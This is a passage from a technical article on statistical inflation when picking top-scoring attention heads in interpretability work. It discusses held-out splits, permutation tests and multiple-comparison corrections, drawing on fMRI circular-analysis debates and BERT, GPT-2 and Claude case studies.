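In a 20-word sentence, a head that attends to a random word picks the right one about 5% of the time. At that rate, a single head would get at least six of 27 cases right only about once in 540 attempts. But with 384 independent heads, the chance that at least one does so is about 51%. A search over an untrained model can therefore easily find a head that seems to score more than four times chance.

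Because Htut and colleagues count links in either direction, each head gets two chances to match, which raises the chance level to close to 10%. At that level, the best of 384 independent heads would be expected to score about eight, and would almost always beat six. Either many of the untrained heads attend to the same words, so there are fewer separate chances than heads, or the sentences with clausal subjects are longer than 20 words and harder to match by accident.

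Noise doesn't fully explain the untrained model's results, though. The model also scored 16.8% on ordinary subjects, where there are plenty of cases. If every head had a true accuracy of 10%, the best of 384 should score about 12%, and 16.8% would be more than eight standard errors above chance. At least one untrained head therefore seems to link subjects to verbs better than chance.

The weights of an untrained head are random, but they stay the same from one sentence to the next, so the head can consistently prefer certain words or positions. Among 384 heads with arbitrary preferences, some will happen to match where subjects appear in English sentences. Such a head would probably do about as well on new text, so held-out data would confirm its score, and it takes a comparison with a trained model to expose the coincidence.

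Searching an untrained model is a good control because the search covers the same number of heads and uses the same test cases. It can still understate how much luck contributes to a trained model's score, because luck adds more to a search among moderately good heads than to one among bad heads. The standard error on 27 cases is 5.8 percentage points at 10% accuracy and 9.6 at 50%. An untrained model may also lack the trained model's many heads that attend to neighbouring words.

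The problem also affects other interpretability methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists several kinds that can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, including some that intervene on the model. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Analyses that were standard at the time identified brain regions that appeared to respond. The paper argues that researchers should treat an interpretability result as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternative explanations. For a top-scoring head, an untrained model and a positional rule are two obvious alternatives.

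### When the inflation is small

The examples with equally good heads are close to the worst case for inflation. If one head is far better than the others, it gets the top score regardless of noise, so its score is barely inflated on average.

With only two heads, this is easy to calculate. Let d be the difference between their true scores, s the standard error of each, and φ the density of the standard normal distribution. If their noise is independent, the winner's expected excess over its own true score is

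```
excess = √2 · s · φ( d / (√2 · s) )
```

The following values, in percentage points, use the standard error for an accuracy of 50%:

| True difference between the heads | 27 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4 | 0.9 |
| 5 points | 5.1 | 0.07 |
| 20 points | 1.8 | 0.00 |

When one of two heads is truly five points better, the inflation nearly disappears with 1,000 cases but hardly shrinks with 27. The better head scores higher about 99% of the time with 1,000 cases, but only about 64% of the time with 27.

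For a whole model, we can compare the noise with the real differences between heads. If the true scores roughly follow a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the share of the winner's lead over the average head that is due to noise is, on average,

```
noise share = s² / (s² + τ²)
```

When τ is 15 points, the share is 1% for 1,000 cases and 29% for 27 cases. Real models often have a few heads that score far above the rest, and those heads' scores are inflated less than this formula implies.

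A near tie affects which head is selected more than it affects the score. In mlxterp's search for induction heads, the top two heads were only 0.001 apart and the third was far behind. Which of the top two ranks first is almost random, but choosing the better of two adds at most about 0.6 standard errors to the score, so it is still a fine estimate for that kind of text.

Even a small inflation can exceed a head's advantage over a baseline. With 10,000 test cases, luck alone would add about 1.3 points to the top score among 288 equally good, independent candidates. BERT's gain over the baseline for noun compounds was only 0.2 points.

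### Heads that behave alike

All heads in a search are scored on the same text, so the errors in their scores are usually correlated. If a test set contains unusually many easy sentences, most heads will score higher than they should, but this won't make any particular head more likely to be selected.

Suppose the noise of every pair of heads has the same correlation ρ. Each head's noise then consists of a part that all of them share and a part of its own, and only its own part affects which head wins. The expected excess becomes

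```
excess = √(1 − ρ) · s · (average maximum of m standard normal draws)
```

For 384 heads, the excess is 3.0 standard errors when ρ is 0, 2.1 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.9 when ρ is 0.9. Similarly, if 144 heads fell into 20 groups, and the heads within each group always attended to the same word, the search would effectively have 20 candidates and the excess would fall from 2.6 standard errors to 1.9.

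So the formulas for independent heads give roughly an upper limit on the bias from choosing the winner. Correlation reduces only that bias. The noise that the heads share is still in the score, and 27 test cases are too few to estimate any head's accuracy well, even if the head was chosen in advance.

### Counting the whole search

The m in these formulas is the number of results that could have been reported, which is often much larger than the number of heads. Imagine a researcher who searches 144 heads in both directions, tries three detectors, scores each with and without the first token, and repeats everything on five sets of prompts. That makes

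```
144 · 2 · 3 · 2 · 5 = 8,640
```

results to choose from. If the paper reports the best one and describes a search over 144 heads, readers will underestimate how much luck may have contributed.

Because the bound grows slowly, the inflation stays small if the test set is large. With 1,000 cases per prompt set and a true accuracy of 50% for everything tried, the expected excess can't be more than about 6.7 points, compared with 4.2 for 144 independent heads. With only 27 cases, the bound rises to 41 points.

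The inflation depends on the kind of choices tried as well as their number. For a pattern of ones and zeros, trying "abs" after "mul" gives no extra chance of finding a better head, because the ranking stays the same. Excluding the first token changes the scores but uses the same sentences, so some of the noise remains the same. A new set of prompts brings entirely new noise. Even with one head fixed in advance, reporting the best of five prompt sets adds about 1.2 standard errors to the score, which is 8 points if each set has 50 cases.

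If a researcher tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the most convincing list of heads, the number of heads on the list also depends on noise, even if nobody reports a single best head. Ideas that someone drops after looking at a few attention maps also count as attempts, so it helps to record each one at the time.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists argued at length about the same error in 2009. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels. Researchers often searched for the voxels that responded most strongly, then used the same data to report how strong the response was. Interpretability researchers usually find a top-scoring attention head the same way, using the same data to pick the head and to report its score.

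Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, used the term "double dipping" for selecting and analyzing with the same data. They examined all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found that 57 (42%) included at least one analysis that wasn't independent of the selection, and another 20 gave too little information to judge. They didn't conclude that all 57 were wrong, since the distortion might be small or unimportant to the main claim.

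In one demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels using all the recordings from an experiment, then divided the recordings into a training half and a test half. A classifier using these voxels appeared to identify what kind of object a person was looking at and which task they were doing, each with over 90% accuracy. Random numbers in place of the recordings gave equivalent results. When they selected the voxels without using the test half, accuracy fell to about 75% for the kind of object and to chance for the task. A researcher who picks a head using all the texts and then cross-validates a classifier built on that head also splits the data too late.

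In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (2009), Vul, Harris and colleagues estimated that even a perfect relationship should produce a correlation of only about 0.74, because brain scans and personality questionnaires are both unreliable. Many papers reported higher correlations. The team asked the researchers behind 55 papers how they had calculated theirs. Of the 53 who answered, 28 had selected voxels because they correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

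"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" correlated temperatures at a weather station in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 stocks and other financial instruments over ten trading days. Averaging only the strongest correlations gave −0.87. Because the same ten days of data were used both to select the instruments and to calculate the average, this figure is not evidence that the temperatures predict prices.

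### False specialisation

Selection can also make a head look specialised when it isn't. Vul and colleagues describe a study of jealousy in which activity in one brain region had a correlation of 0.88 with men's jealousy and −0.03 with women's, while activity in another had a correlation of −0.07 for men and 0.88 for women. The first region had been selected for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so selection inflated only the high values and exaggerated the difference between the sexes.

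The same thing happens with heads. Take 144 heads that all have a true accuracy of 50% on two functions, with 100 test cases for each. On average, the two winners would look like this:

| | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Top head for A | 63 | 50 |
| Top head for B | 50 | 63 |

Someone who saw only this table would reasonably conclude that each head specialises in a different function, although no head in the model does.

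Selecting and scoring on the same data can inflate a result even when the effect is real. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B but inactive in C and D. They selected voxels by how much more active they were in A than in D, using a strict correction for the number of voxels. In 20 of 100 simulations, the selected region appeared significantly more active in A than in B at the 5% level, four times as often as it should have. By analogy, a head that does serve a function can still look more specialised in it than it is.

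### The replies

The critics of these papers mostly accepted that the numbers were inflated. What they disputed was how much this mattered.

Nichols and Poline (2009), in their *Commentary on Vul et al.*, distinguish showing that an effect exists from estimating its size. If researchers use a threshold that accounts for the number of voxels searched, most or all of the voxels that pass it have real correlations, though the estimates are too high. Examples based on pure noise, like the weather station, don't apply to such results. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) similarly defends searching the whole brain as a valid way to find regions with reliable correlations.

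I think this applies to the clausal subjects too. A head with a true accuracy of 26%, the score of the best fixed distance, would get 17 or more of 27 cases (63%) right only about once in 18,000 attempts. The chance that any of 384 such heads would do so is at most about 2%. The MNLI model probably has a head that beats 26%, but 63% is a poor estimate of its accuracy.

The size of the inflation varies by study. Vul and colleagues' *Reply to comments* (2009) mentions the only reanalysis they knew of, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, halving the share of variation explained (the square of the correlation). Five researchers from different sides of the debate later looked for common ground in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues). They agreed that small distortions were common and severe ones less common,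 and that circular estimates are not useful measures of the size of an effect. They disagreed about whether papers should ever present such estimates, even with a warning. Nichols, one of the five, added that the bias disappears as the true effect becomes large compared with the noise, as the two-head example shows.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, blamed small samples more than circularity for inflated correlations. In a study with 20 participants, an observed correlation must reach about 0.6 to pass a threshold of p < 0.005. When he simulated such studies with a true correlation of 0.4, the correlations that passed averaged 0.69. He tested each region separately and didn't search for the best one, but reporting only the correlations that pass a threshold is also a form of selection.

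Small samples also make an effect look more localised than it is, because only a few of the heads that share it will pass the threshold. Suppose 40 heads share a function, each with a true accuracy of 60%, and a researcher tests them on 27 cases with a threshold of 75%. On average, fewer than two will pass, each with an observed score of at least 78%. The researcher would then report one or two excellent heads instead of 40 mediocre ones.

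## Held-out data and corrections for searching many heads

A researcher can remove selection inflation by scoring the chosen head on held-out data, meaning text that played no part in choosing it. The luck that raised the head's first score doesn't carry over to the new text, so the new score is right on average. Significance tests that account for the number of heads show whether the best head scores higher than a search would find by chance, but neither method shows why a head matches the pattern.

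### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the detector, the scoring formula and any threshold before looking at the scores.
2. Divide the texts into two halves at random, keeping every document whole.
3. Score all heads on the first half and pick the best one.
4. Score that head on the second half.
5. Swap the halves and repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. Report the average score on the halves that chose the heads, the average score on the held-out halves, and whether the same head won both times.

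Statisticians call the version with the swap cross-fitting. Here is an invented example with three heads:

| Head | First half | Second half | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 55 | 58.5 |
| B | 58 | 61 | 59.5 |
| C | 40 | 43 | 41.5 |

Head A scores highest on the first half of the texts, with 62, but scores 55 on the second half. Head B scores highest on the second half, with 61, and scores 58 on the first. The selected heads average 61.5 on the halves used to select them and 56.5 on the held-out halves, so selection inflates the score by an estimated 5 points. A researcher who used all the texts at once would report head B with a score of 59.5.

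Swapping the halves also corrects for differences in their difficulty. If the first half happens to contain easier sentences, the gap is too large in one direction and too small in the other, and the two errors cancel in the average. The average gap can't be negative, because each half's winner scores at least as high on that half as the other half's winner does. It is exactly zero when the same head wins both times, which is a good sign but doesn't prove that the score contains no luck, since chance can raise the same head's score on both halves.

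The gap also overstates the inflation in a search over all the texts, because each half has fewer cases, which makes its scores noisier. With 144 equally good heads, the winner's score is about 4 points too high in a search over all 1,000 words, but about 6 points too high in a search over half of them.

One swap gives only two winners, so it helps to repeat the procedure with, say, 100 random splits and count how often each head wins. If two heads are far ahead of the others and 5 points apart in true accuracy, the same head will win on both halves of 500 words about 89% of the time. If all 144 heads are equally good, this will happen less than 1% of the time. Frequent changes of winner with a small gap suggest that several heads perform about equally well, in which case the paper should name all of them.

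### Why documents have to stay whole

Tokens from the same document share a topic, an author and often whole phrases. If a researcher assigns individual tokens to the two halves at random, both halves contain tokens from every document. A head that happens to suit some of these documents then gets an inflated score in both halves.

Suppose again that 144 independent heads all have a true accuracy of 50%, and that the 1,000 test words come from 50 passages of 20 words, with a correlation of 0.2 between outcomes within a passage. The two ways of splitting give very different results:

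| Split | Winner on the selecting half | Same head on the held-out half | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| By word | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| By passage | 63 | 50 | 13 |

Splitting by word leaves the held-out score 7 points too high and makes the inflation look small. Splitting by passage gives the correct held-out score of 50%. The score on the half used to select the head becomes less accurate, because 25 whole passages are a noisier sample than half of each of 50 passages, but nobody should rely on that score anyway.

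The same applies to prompts made from one template, questions about one article, and turns in one conversation. Copies and near-copies of a text also belong in the same half.

### Choosing BERT heads on parliamentary debates

Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, looked for the heads in BERT-base that link grammatically related words. They chose the heads using 1,000 sentences from EuroParl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, which an automatic parser had annotated for grammar. They tested the resulting sentence trees on PUD, a separate set of 1,000 annotated sentences.

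They don't say which text they used to measure accuracy on individual relations, but it was probably PUD as well. The heads' scores for clausal subjects are all multiples of 1/29, which suggests that the text had 29 clausal subjects. PUD has 30, including three passive ones, according to Universal Dependencies.

Limisiewicz and colleagues repeated the selection with 1, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 1,000 annotated sentences to find out how many it needs. For relations between single words or short phrases, such as determiners and objects, the heads chosen on 10 sentences already beat the positional baseline, and using more than 20 helped only a little. For clausal relations, where a whole clause depends on another word, accuracy kept improving with more data.

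Ten sentences usually contain many determiners, and BERT's best head for determiners gets 95% right, so it is easy to find with a sample that small. Clausal subjects occur in about one sentence in 35, so a sample of ten sentences has roughly a 75% chance of containing none, and the choice of head would then be arbitrary.

Ten sentences are enough to choose a head, but estimating its accuracy takes far more, since even 100 cases leave a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Small selection sets also lower accuracy when a method combines many heads. Limisiewicz and colleagues used their selected heads to build a tree for each sentence. They attached 52.0% of words correctly when they chose the heads on 1,000 sentences, but only 43.6% when they chose them on 20.

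After initial experiments, Limisiewicz and colleagues changed three conventions in the annotations to match what BERT's attention seemed to do, for instance by treating "there" in "there is a spoon" as a subject. For attention from verbs to their subjects, the changes raised accuracy from 70.1% to 76.0%. They don't mention which sentences prompted the changes. If these included test sentences, the test data influenced what counted as a correct answer, even though the heads were selected on separate data. The tree scores avoid this problem because they use the original annotations.

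### What one winner leaves out

Limisiewicz and colleagues also chose groups of up to four heads for each relation. They ranked the heads by accuracy on the selection data and went down the list, adding a head whenever averaging its attention map with those already in the group improved the group's accuracy. Once a group had four members, a new head could replace an old one. These are some of the results, with the direction of attention that gave the group its best score:

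| Relation | Attention from | Baseline | Best head | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | determiner | 56.5 | 95.2 | 97.2 |
| Direct object | object | 39.2 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| Subject | verb | 45.8 | 62.7 | 76.0 |
| Noun modifier | modified noun | 25.4 | 41.5 | 54.7 |
| Adverbial clause | clause | 9.3 | 26.3 | 40.7 |
| Clausal subject | governing word | 20.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |

The best single head does nearly as well as the group on determiners and direct objects, but the group gains more than 13 points over it on subjects, noun modifiers and adverbial clauses. The group gains nothing on clausal subjects, though 29 cases are too few to show much either way. The best head got 9 of them right, compared with about 6 for the baseline, which scored 20%.

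Some heads divide a relation by distance. The ninth head of layer 3 finds an adjective's noun when the two are at most two positions apart, and the tenth head of layer 7 finds it when they are further apart, as in "a stable, green economy". Most adjectives are right next to their noun, so one head can do well alone. The best single head for adjectives gets 90.6% right, and the group of heads raises that only to 93.8%.

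Held-out data matters even more for groups than for single heads. BERT-base has 144 heads but about 17 million possible groups of four. The step-by-step search tries only a tiny fraction of these groups, but it still has many more chances to fit noise than a search over single heads. The gain on separate sentences is therefore much better evidence than a gain on the selection data. In the tree experiment, using groups instead of one head per relation and direction raised the share of correctly attached words from 37.4% to 52.0%. Limisiewicz and colleagues also tried an older method that takes whole trees from a single head, and it reached 37.2%. They chose that head by its score on the test sentences, which if anything favoured the older method.

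### Choosing heads on generated sentences

In *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022) looked for heads that distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They tested the heads on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 sentence pairs such as "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" The pairs fall into 67 types and cover 12 grammatical phenomena.

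One of their scores treats an attention map as a network of linked tokens. It keeps the strongest set of links that connects all the tokens without a loop, then averages their weights. In the basic version, the sentence with the higher average is taken as the head's choice. With 144 heads and two decision rules for each, every search had 288 candidates.

Cherniavskii and colleagues generated up to 100 new pairs of each type, made sure that none of them occurred in BLiMP, and selected heads on these. They then measured the percentage of BLiMP pairs that the selected heads got right:

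| Heads used | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| All 144, by majority vote | 64.8 | 74.3 |
| Best head overall | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| Best head for each phenomenon | 81.7 | 86.5 |
| Best group | 84.3 | 87.8 |

A single well-chosen head outperforms the vote of all 144, and a group of selected heads does better still. The groups had 9 to 59 heads and came from a search that added two heads at a time, so scores on the pairs used to select them would alone have been weak evidence of how well they perform.

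The search chose the best group of heads for its performance on all phenomena together, so a single head could still do better on one of them. On sentences with omitted words, BERT's group got 78.4% right, while the best single head for that phenomenon got 89.1%.

Cherniavskii and colleagues ran the experiment five times and reported the highest accuracy, so some selection remains in the published numbers. In their closest comparison, the RoBERTa group reached 88.9% with a second scoring method, just above the human 88.6%. The best of five runs exceeds their average by about 1.2 standard deviations, so a standard deviation of 0.3 points between runs would be enough to produce that lead. In an experiment on the amount of selection data, they averaged over ten runs instead, which avoids this problem.

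The generated pairs are also less independent of BLiMP than a new corpus would be. They belong to the same 67 types, and the scripts that produced them come from BLiMP's first author. If the ungrammatical sentences of one type share an accidental feature, such as an unusual word at the end, a head that responds to that feature will succeed on both sets. Leaving out whole types during selection would be a stricter test.

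### Opposite folds in a study of counting

Xue, Wilson and Xiong applied the split to current models in *Counting on Thinking* (September 2026). They showed language models a series of letters, one per turn, and asked which of two target letters had appeared more often. They wanted to know where the model attends when it answers, and whether this changes if it first reasons in writing.

Averaging over all heads would have mixed attention to the letters with attention that serves other functions. Xue and colleagues therefore split the conversations into even-numbered and odd-numbered folds. Within each fold, they ranked the heads in five layers by their attention to the letters and kept the smallest set that accounted for at least 90% of that attention. They then measured these heads on the other fold, so the choice of heads to measure on a trial never depended on that trial. Some conversations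 contained ten games, which they kept in the same fold because earlier games could influence later ones.

Keeping a set of heads instead of only the top-scoring one makes the result less sensitive to near ties. In the experiment with ten games, each set contained 15 heads for the two Qwen models and 17 for the two Gemma models. In the single-game experiment, the selected heads attended mostly to the first and last letters, with or without written reasoning.

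Selection inflation was probably a minor risk for that result. The finding concerns how heads distributed their attention among the letters, but Xue and colleagues chose heads by their total attention to the letters, so favouring the last letter in particular didn't make a head more likely to be chosen. Still, splitting the data takes almost no extra work and makes this argument unnecessary.

Their confidence intervals understate the full uncertainty. To see whether attention became more concentrated over repeated games, they resampled the conversations 49,999 times but kept the selected heads fixed, so the resulting interval, as they note, describes those heads. To include the uncertainty about which heads to select, they would have had to repeat the selection in every resample.

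### What splitting costs

Choosing a head on half the data and scoring it on the other half makes the choice less reliable and the score noisier. Swapping the halves recovers most of the lost precision in the score but doesn't improve the choice.

In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) studied this trade-off in online experiments, where a company tests several versions of a page and adopts the best. They simulated experiments with different effect sizes and compared several corrections. When the versions were similar or moderately different, cross-fitting was best at removing the bias in the estimate for the chosen version. When they differed greatly (by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes), the uncorrected score did best because it had hardly any bias. Using all the data was the best way to choose a version in every case.

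Heads differ from web pages because there are many more of them and they all read the same text, so the exact thresholds may not apply. Someone who only wants a promising head for further experiments should still search all the data, but publishing the head's accuracy still requires held-out text, unless the winner is far ahead and the test set is large.

Splitting the data is hardly worthwhile when there are only 27 cases, as there were for clausal subjects in the earlier BERT study. Each half would have 13 or 14 cases and a standard error of up to 14 percentage points. The only real solution is to collect more examples.

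### A permutation test for the best head

A permutation test can check whether any head matches a pattern better than chance. It measures chance performance directly by breaking the link between the text and the correct answers, then repeating the whole search.

How a researcher breaks that link determines what counts as chance. For grammatical relations, a good choice is to shuffle the distances between words and their targets. The following example uses three direct objects and their verbs:

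| Sentence | Object | Verb | Distance | Shuffled distance | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday she quickly ate the cake | cake | ate | 2 | 1 | the |
| On Sundays he drinks tea | tea | drinks | 1 | 4 | On |
| Last year they bought a very old car | car | bought | 4 | 2 | very |

A head that always attends two words back gets one of three right both before and after the shuffle, while a head that attends to the verb goes from three right to none. The shuffled targets have the same distances as the real ones, so a head gets no credit for attending at a fixed distance, however common that distance is.

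The full test has five steps:

1. Score every head against the real targets and note the highest score.
2. Shuffle the distances among the cases to get new targets.
3. Score every head against the new targets and keep only the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
5. Count how often the highest shuffled score equals or exceeds the highest real one.

With n for that count and N for the number of shuffles, the p-value is

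```
p = (n + 1) / (N + 1)
```

For example, if 299 of 9,999 shuffles produce a top score at least as high as the real one, p is 300/10,000, or 0.03. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the real arrangement as one of the possible ones, so p is never zero. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this formula with 500 random comparisons, so its smallest possible p-value is about 0.002.

There are too many possible orders to try them all. According to *Fast Random Permutation Tests Enable Objective Evaluation of Methods*, a paper on brain imaging, a series of only 80 measurements has about 7 · 10¹¹⁸ orders, so researchers use a random sample of perhaps 10,000. Testing heads this way takes little computation, because the model runs only once and each shuffle looks up different cells in the stored attention maps.

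Keeping only the maximum corrects for the size of the search. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, another imaging paper, explains why: a search produces at least one false positive exactly when its highest score passes the threshold. If only 5% of shuffled searches have a top score above some value, a researcher can therefore use that value as the threshold for all heads. Every shuffle scores all heads against the same new targets, so heads that behave alike in the real data also behave alike in the shuffled data, and the test needs no formula for their correlation.

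A shuffled distance can point outside its sentence, so the researcher should swap distances only between positions with enough words on the relevant side. If the search covered both directions of attention or several detectors, step 3 has to cover them too, after converting their scores to a common scale.

The unit of shuffling also limits how strong the evidence can be. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) swaps labels within matched pairs of inputs, and runs the test only if the selection data and the evaluation data each contain at least eight different pairs. Eight pairs allow 2⁸, or 256, arrangements. Four allow only 16, so the p-value could never be below 0.06. Copies of a pair don't count towards the eight, because running the same prompt again adds no information.

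Other shuffles test weaker claims. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) tests one head at a time by shuffling its attention weights over all tokens except the first and the current one. This shows whether the head attends to certain tokens more than it would if its weights were placed at random. A head that always attends to nearby tokens could pass easily whenever the tokens of interest are nearby.

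### Bonferroni and false-discovery-rate corrections

A simpler approach is to compute a p-value for each head and use a stricter significance threshold. If no head has the function, testing 144 heads at the 0.05 level without correction produces 144 · 0.05 = 7.2 false positives on average. If the tests are also independent, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99.9%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 144 heads, each head needs a p-value below 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. If a rule of thumb gets 40% right on 1,000 cases, a head has to score about 45% to count as better, compared with 42.5% if it had been the only head tested. With 27 cases instead of 1,000, a head from the same search would need about 72%.

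Holm's variant of the Bonferroni correction compares the smallest p-value with the same threshold, the significance level divided by 144. It then divides the level by 143 for the second smallest, by 142 for the third, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer heads, so there is little reason to prefer the original.

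The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all the heads that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

```
p(k) ≤ k · 0.05 / 144
```

where k is its rank. That head and all those before it pass. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) describes the method as much less conservative than Bonferroni and common in exploratory work. It suits a list of candidates, where one wrong entry in 20 does little harm. It isn't the right guarantee for a paper that picks one head from the list and builds its argument on it.

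| Method | What it limits | p-value that a head needs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Errors for each head separately | 0.05 |
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false positive | 0.00035 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false positives | 0.00035 for a head that passes alone, 0.0035 if ten pass |
| Permutation of the maximum | Chance of any false positive | About 0.0026 if 144 heads behave like 20 |

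As the last row shows, Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when many heads behave alike. The permutation test of the maximum adjusts for this automatically, so it is usually the better choice for attention heads. It can also reach 0.05 with only 19 shuffles, whereas a separate permutation test for each head would need at least 2,879 to reach the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00035. Using more than 19 shuffles makes the result more stable.

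Kadir and Sonntag (2026) ran into this limit in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* when they compared 12 sets of heads with random sets from the same layers. With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, which cannot remain significant after correction for 12 tests. For the two most promising sets, they drew 250 random sets, which lowered the minimum to 0.004, or 0.048 after correction.

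All these corrections count only the tests that the researcher includes, and leaving out part of the search can make a result look much stronger. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports four heads that were important in ablation experiments on Google's Gemma 4 31B, all of which ranked among the top 38 of 192 heads on a text-copying score. Four heads picked at random would all rank that high with probability 0.0013. A permutation test that also allowed for choosing the best of three detectors and three cutoffs gave a p-value of 0.0133, ten times as high but still below 0.05.

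That test left out a fifth head, which the ablation experiments had also identified but which ranked only 114th on the copying score. Including it makes four successes out of five, with a p-value of 0.006 before correcting for the detectors and cutoffs tried. If that correction again raised the p-value tenfold, it would be about 0.06. The factor could be different, but 0.0133 makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

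### Errors that survive a clean split

In the earlier BERT results, the top head for noun compounds was barely more accurate than always picking the next word. If the head simply attends to the next word, it will score about as well on new text, because English noun compounds have the same word order there. Testing on held-out data would remove the selection noise, but it wouldn't distinguish syntax from a positional pattern. A significance test against random attention would have the same problem, with or without a Bonferroni correction.

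The permutation test that keeps distances would detect this behavior. It wouldn't detect a head that attends to the nearest noun, because the shuffled targets often aren't nouns. To rule out such a head, the researcher would have to restrict the shuffled targets to nouns.

Another option is to subtract each head's usual attention to the previous word before testing. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did this when looking for heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning, which is often the previous word. It then applied a false-discovery-rate correction across all heads and training stages. In the larger of two models, 11 heads still passed.

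A head can be mislabeled even when its p-value is extremely small. In *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) searched GPT-2 small for heads that detect whether a word has occurred before. Four heads passed a Bonferroni correction for 144 tests, with p-values below 10⁻²⁰. They attended to a repeated word's first occurrence at least 51 times as strongly as other words attended to a random earlier position. Balogh then kept the length of the text fixed and inserted words that hadn't occurred before. One of the four heads, L3H0, attended to the earlier text every time, whether or not the word was new. Balogh reclassified it because, although the first test had detected a real difference, L3H0 wasn't detecting repeats.

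Agreement between two halves of the data has the same limitation. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) examines a method that scores heads for social bias by comparing their outputs during fair and unfair answers. Scores from the two halves agreed closely, with a reliability of about 0.95. But when Alam asked for very short answers, 59 of 60 were either unfair and named a social group, or fair and named none. The score could therefore reflect bias or merely the mention of a group, and more data of this kind would not separate the two.

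Agreement between two halves of the data also can't show how much a ranking depends on the choices in the detector, because both halves share them. Kadir and Sonntag ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, by their attention to the part of an image that a question refers to. Two random halves of the data had 96 to 99 of their top 100 heads in common. A median of 55 heads stayed in the top 100 when they changed the type of question, and 49 when they measured attention from different tokens, such as the whole question instead of the last token of the prompt.

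## Whether the chosen head keeps its role on other text

Testing on held-out prompts shows whether a head's score holds on similar prompts, but not what the head does on other text. On ordinary text, researchers have found heads that do several unrelated things and heads whose function is much broader than their label suggests. They have also found heads that perform nearly the hypothesised function but don't match the detector.

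### What a held-out score leaves open

A score from narrow prompts measures how reliably a head shows its pattern when the function applies. Calling a head a "multiple-choice head" also implies the reverse, that the text contains a multiple-choice question whenever the head is active. But a head can reliably show its pattern on multiple-choice questions and still be active mostly on other text.

Suppose multiple-choice questions make up 0.1% of passages, and a head is active on 95% of them and on 5% of all other passages. The share of its active passages that contain such a question is

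```
0.001 · 0.95 / (0.001 · 0.95 + 0.999 · 0.05) ≈ 0.019
```

So about 98% of the passages that activate the head have nothing to do with multiple choice. Testing the head on new multiple-choice questions would still confirm the 95% figure, because the test contains no other text.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* measures how far each head's output in GPT-2 small departs from what the head's average attention would predict. The ranking of all 144 heads by this deviation was almost identical on two separate halves of a web-text corpus, with a correlation of 0.999. On individual tokens of such text, the induction heads' deviations were in the bottom third of the model. But when each passage was immediately followed by a copy of itself, the deviations of L5H1, L7H2, L7H10 and L6H9 rose by 0.48 to 0.64, the four largest increases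 of any head. Comparing the two halves did not reveal this change because ordinary text rarely contains the repetition that these heads respond to.

### Three heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to study heads on a broad range of text instead of prompts for one task. The tool groups passages by how strongly the head attends to any token in them. It can also break down a single attention score into pairs of features, directions in the model's activations that correspond to recognisable properties of the text. They found that a head's behaviour on the full range of text "rarely matches what a narrow task suggests".

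Luger and colleagues' clearest case is the line-width head. It reads from one line break to the previous one, but it also links the two halves of split years and the pieces of long words. These three behaviours account for most of the examples they looked at. They also plotted the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which these vary most, and the three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three plots, so it is unlikely that they only look different to a human reader. Luger and colleagues treat such plots as a source of hypotheses, though, because the directions with the most variation may not be the ones that affect attention.

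A label that is mostly correct can still cover too many inputs. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, and the examples suggested that the head links the two tokens in all of these years. When Luger and colleagues tested each year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The 13 years from 1987 to 1999 are a tiny part of the range, but they are probably common in modern text.

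Earlier work had labeled the second head for its role in multiple-choice questions, where it finds the correct answer, but none of its top examples on ordinary text contain one. Luger and colleagues found the same general arrangement in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, and two-speaker dialogue. A feature at the token being read marks some content as relevant, and another feature at the reading token indicates that the model is about to produce matching content. The head connects the two and copies what it finds.

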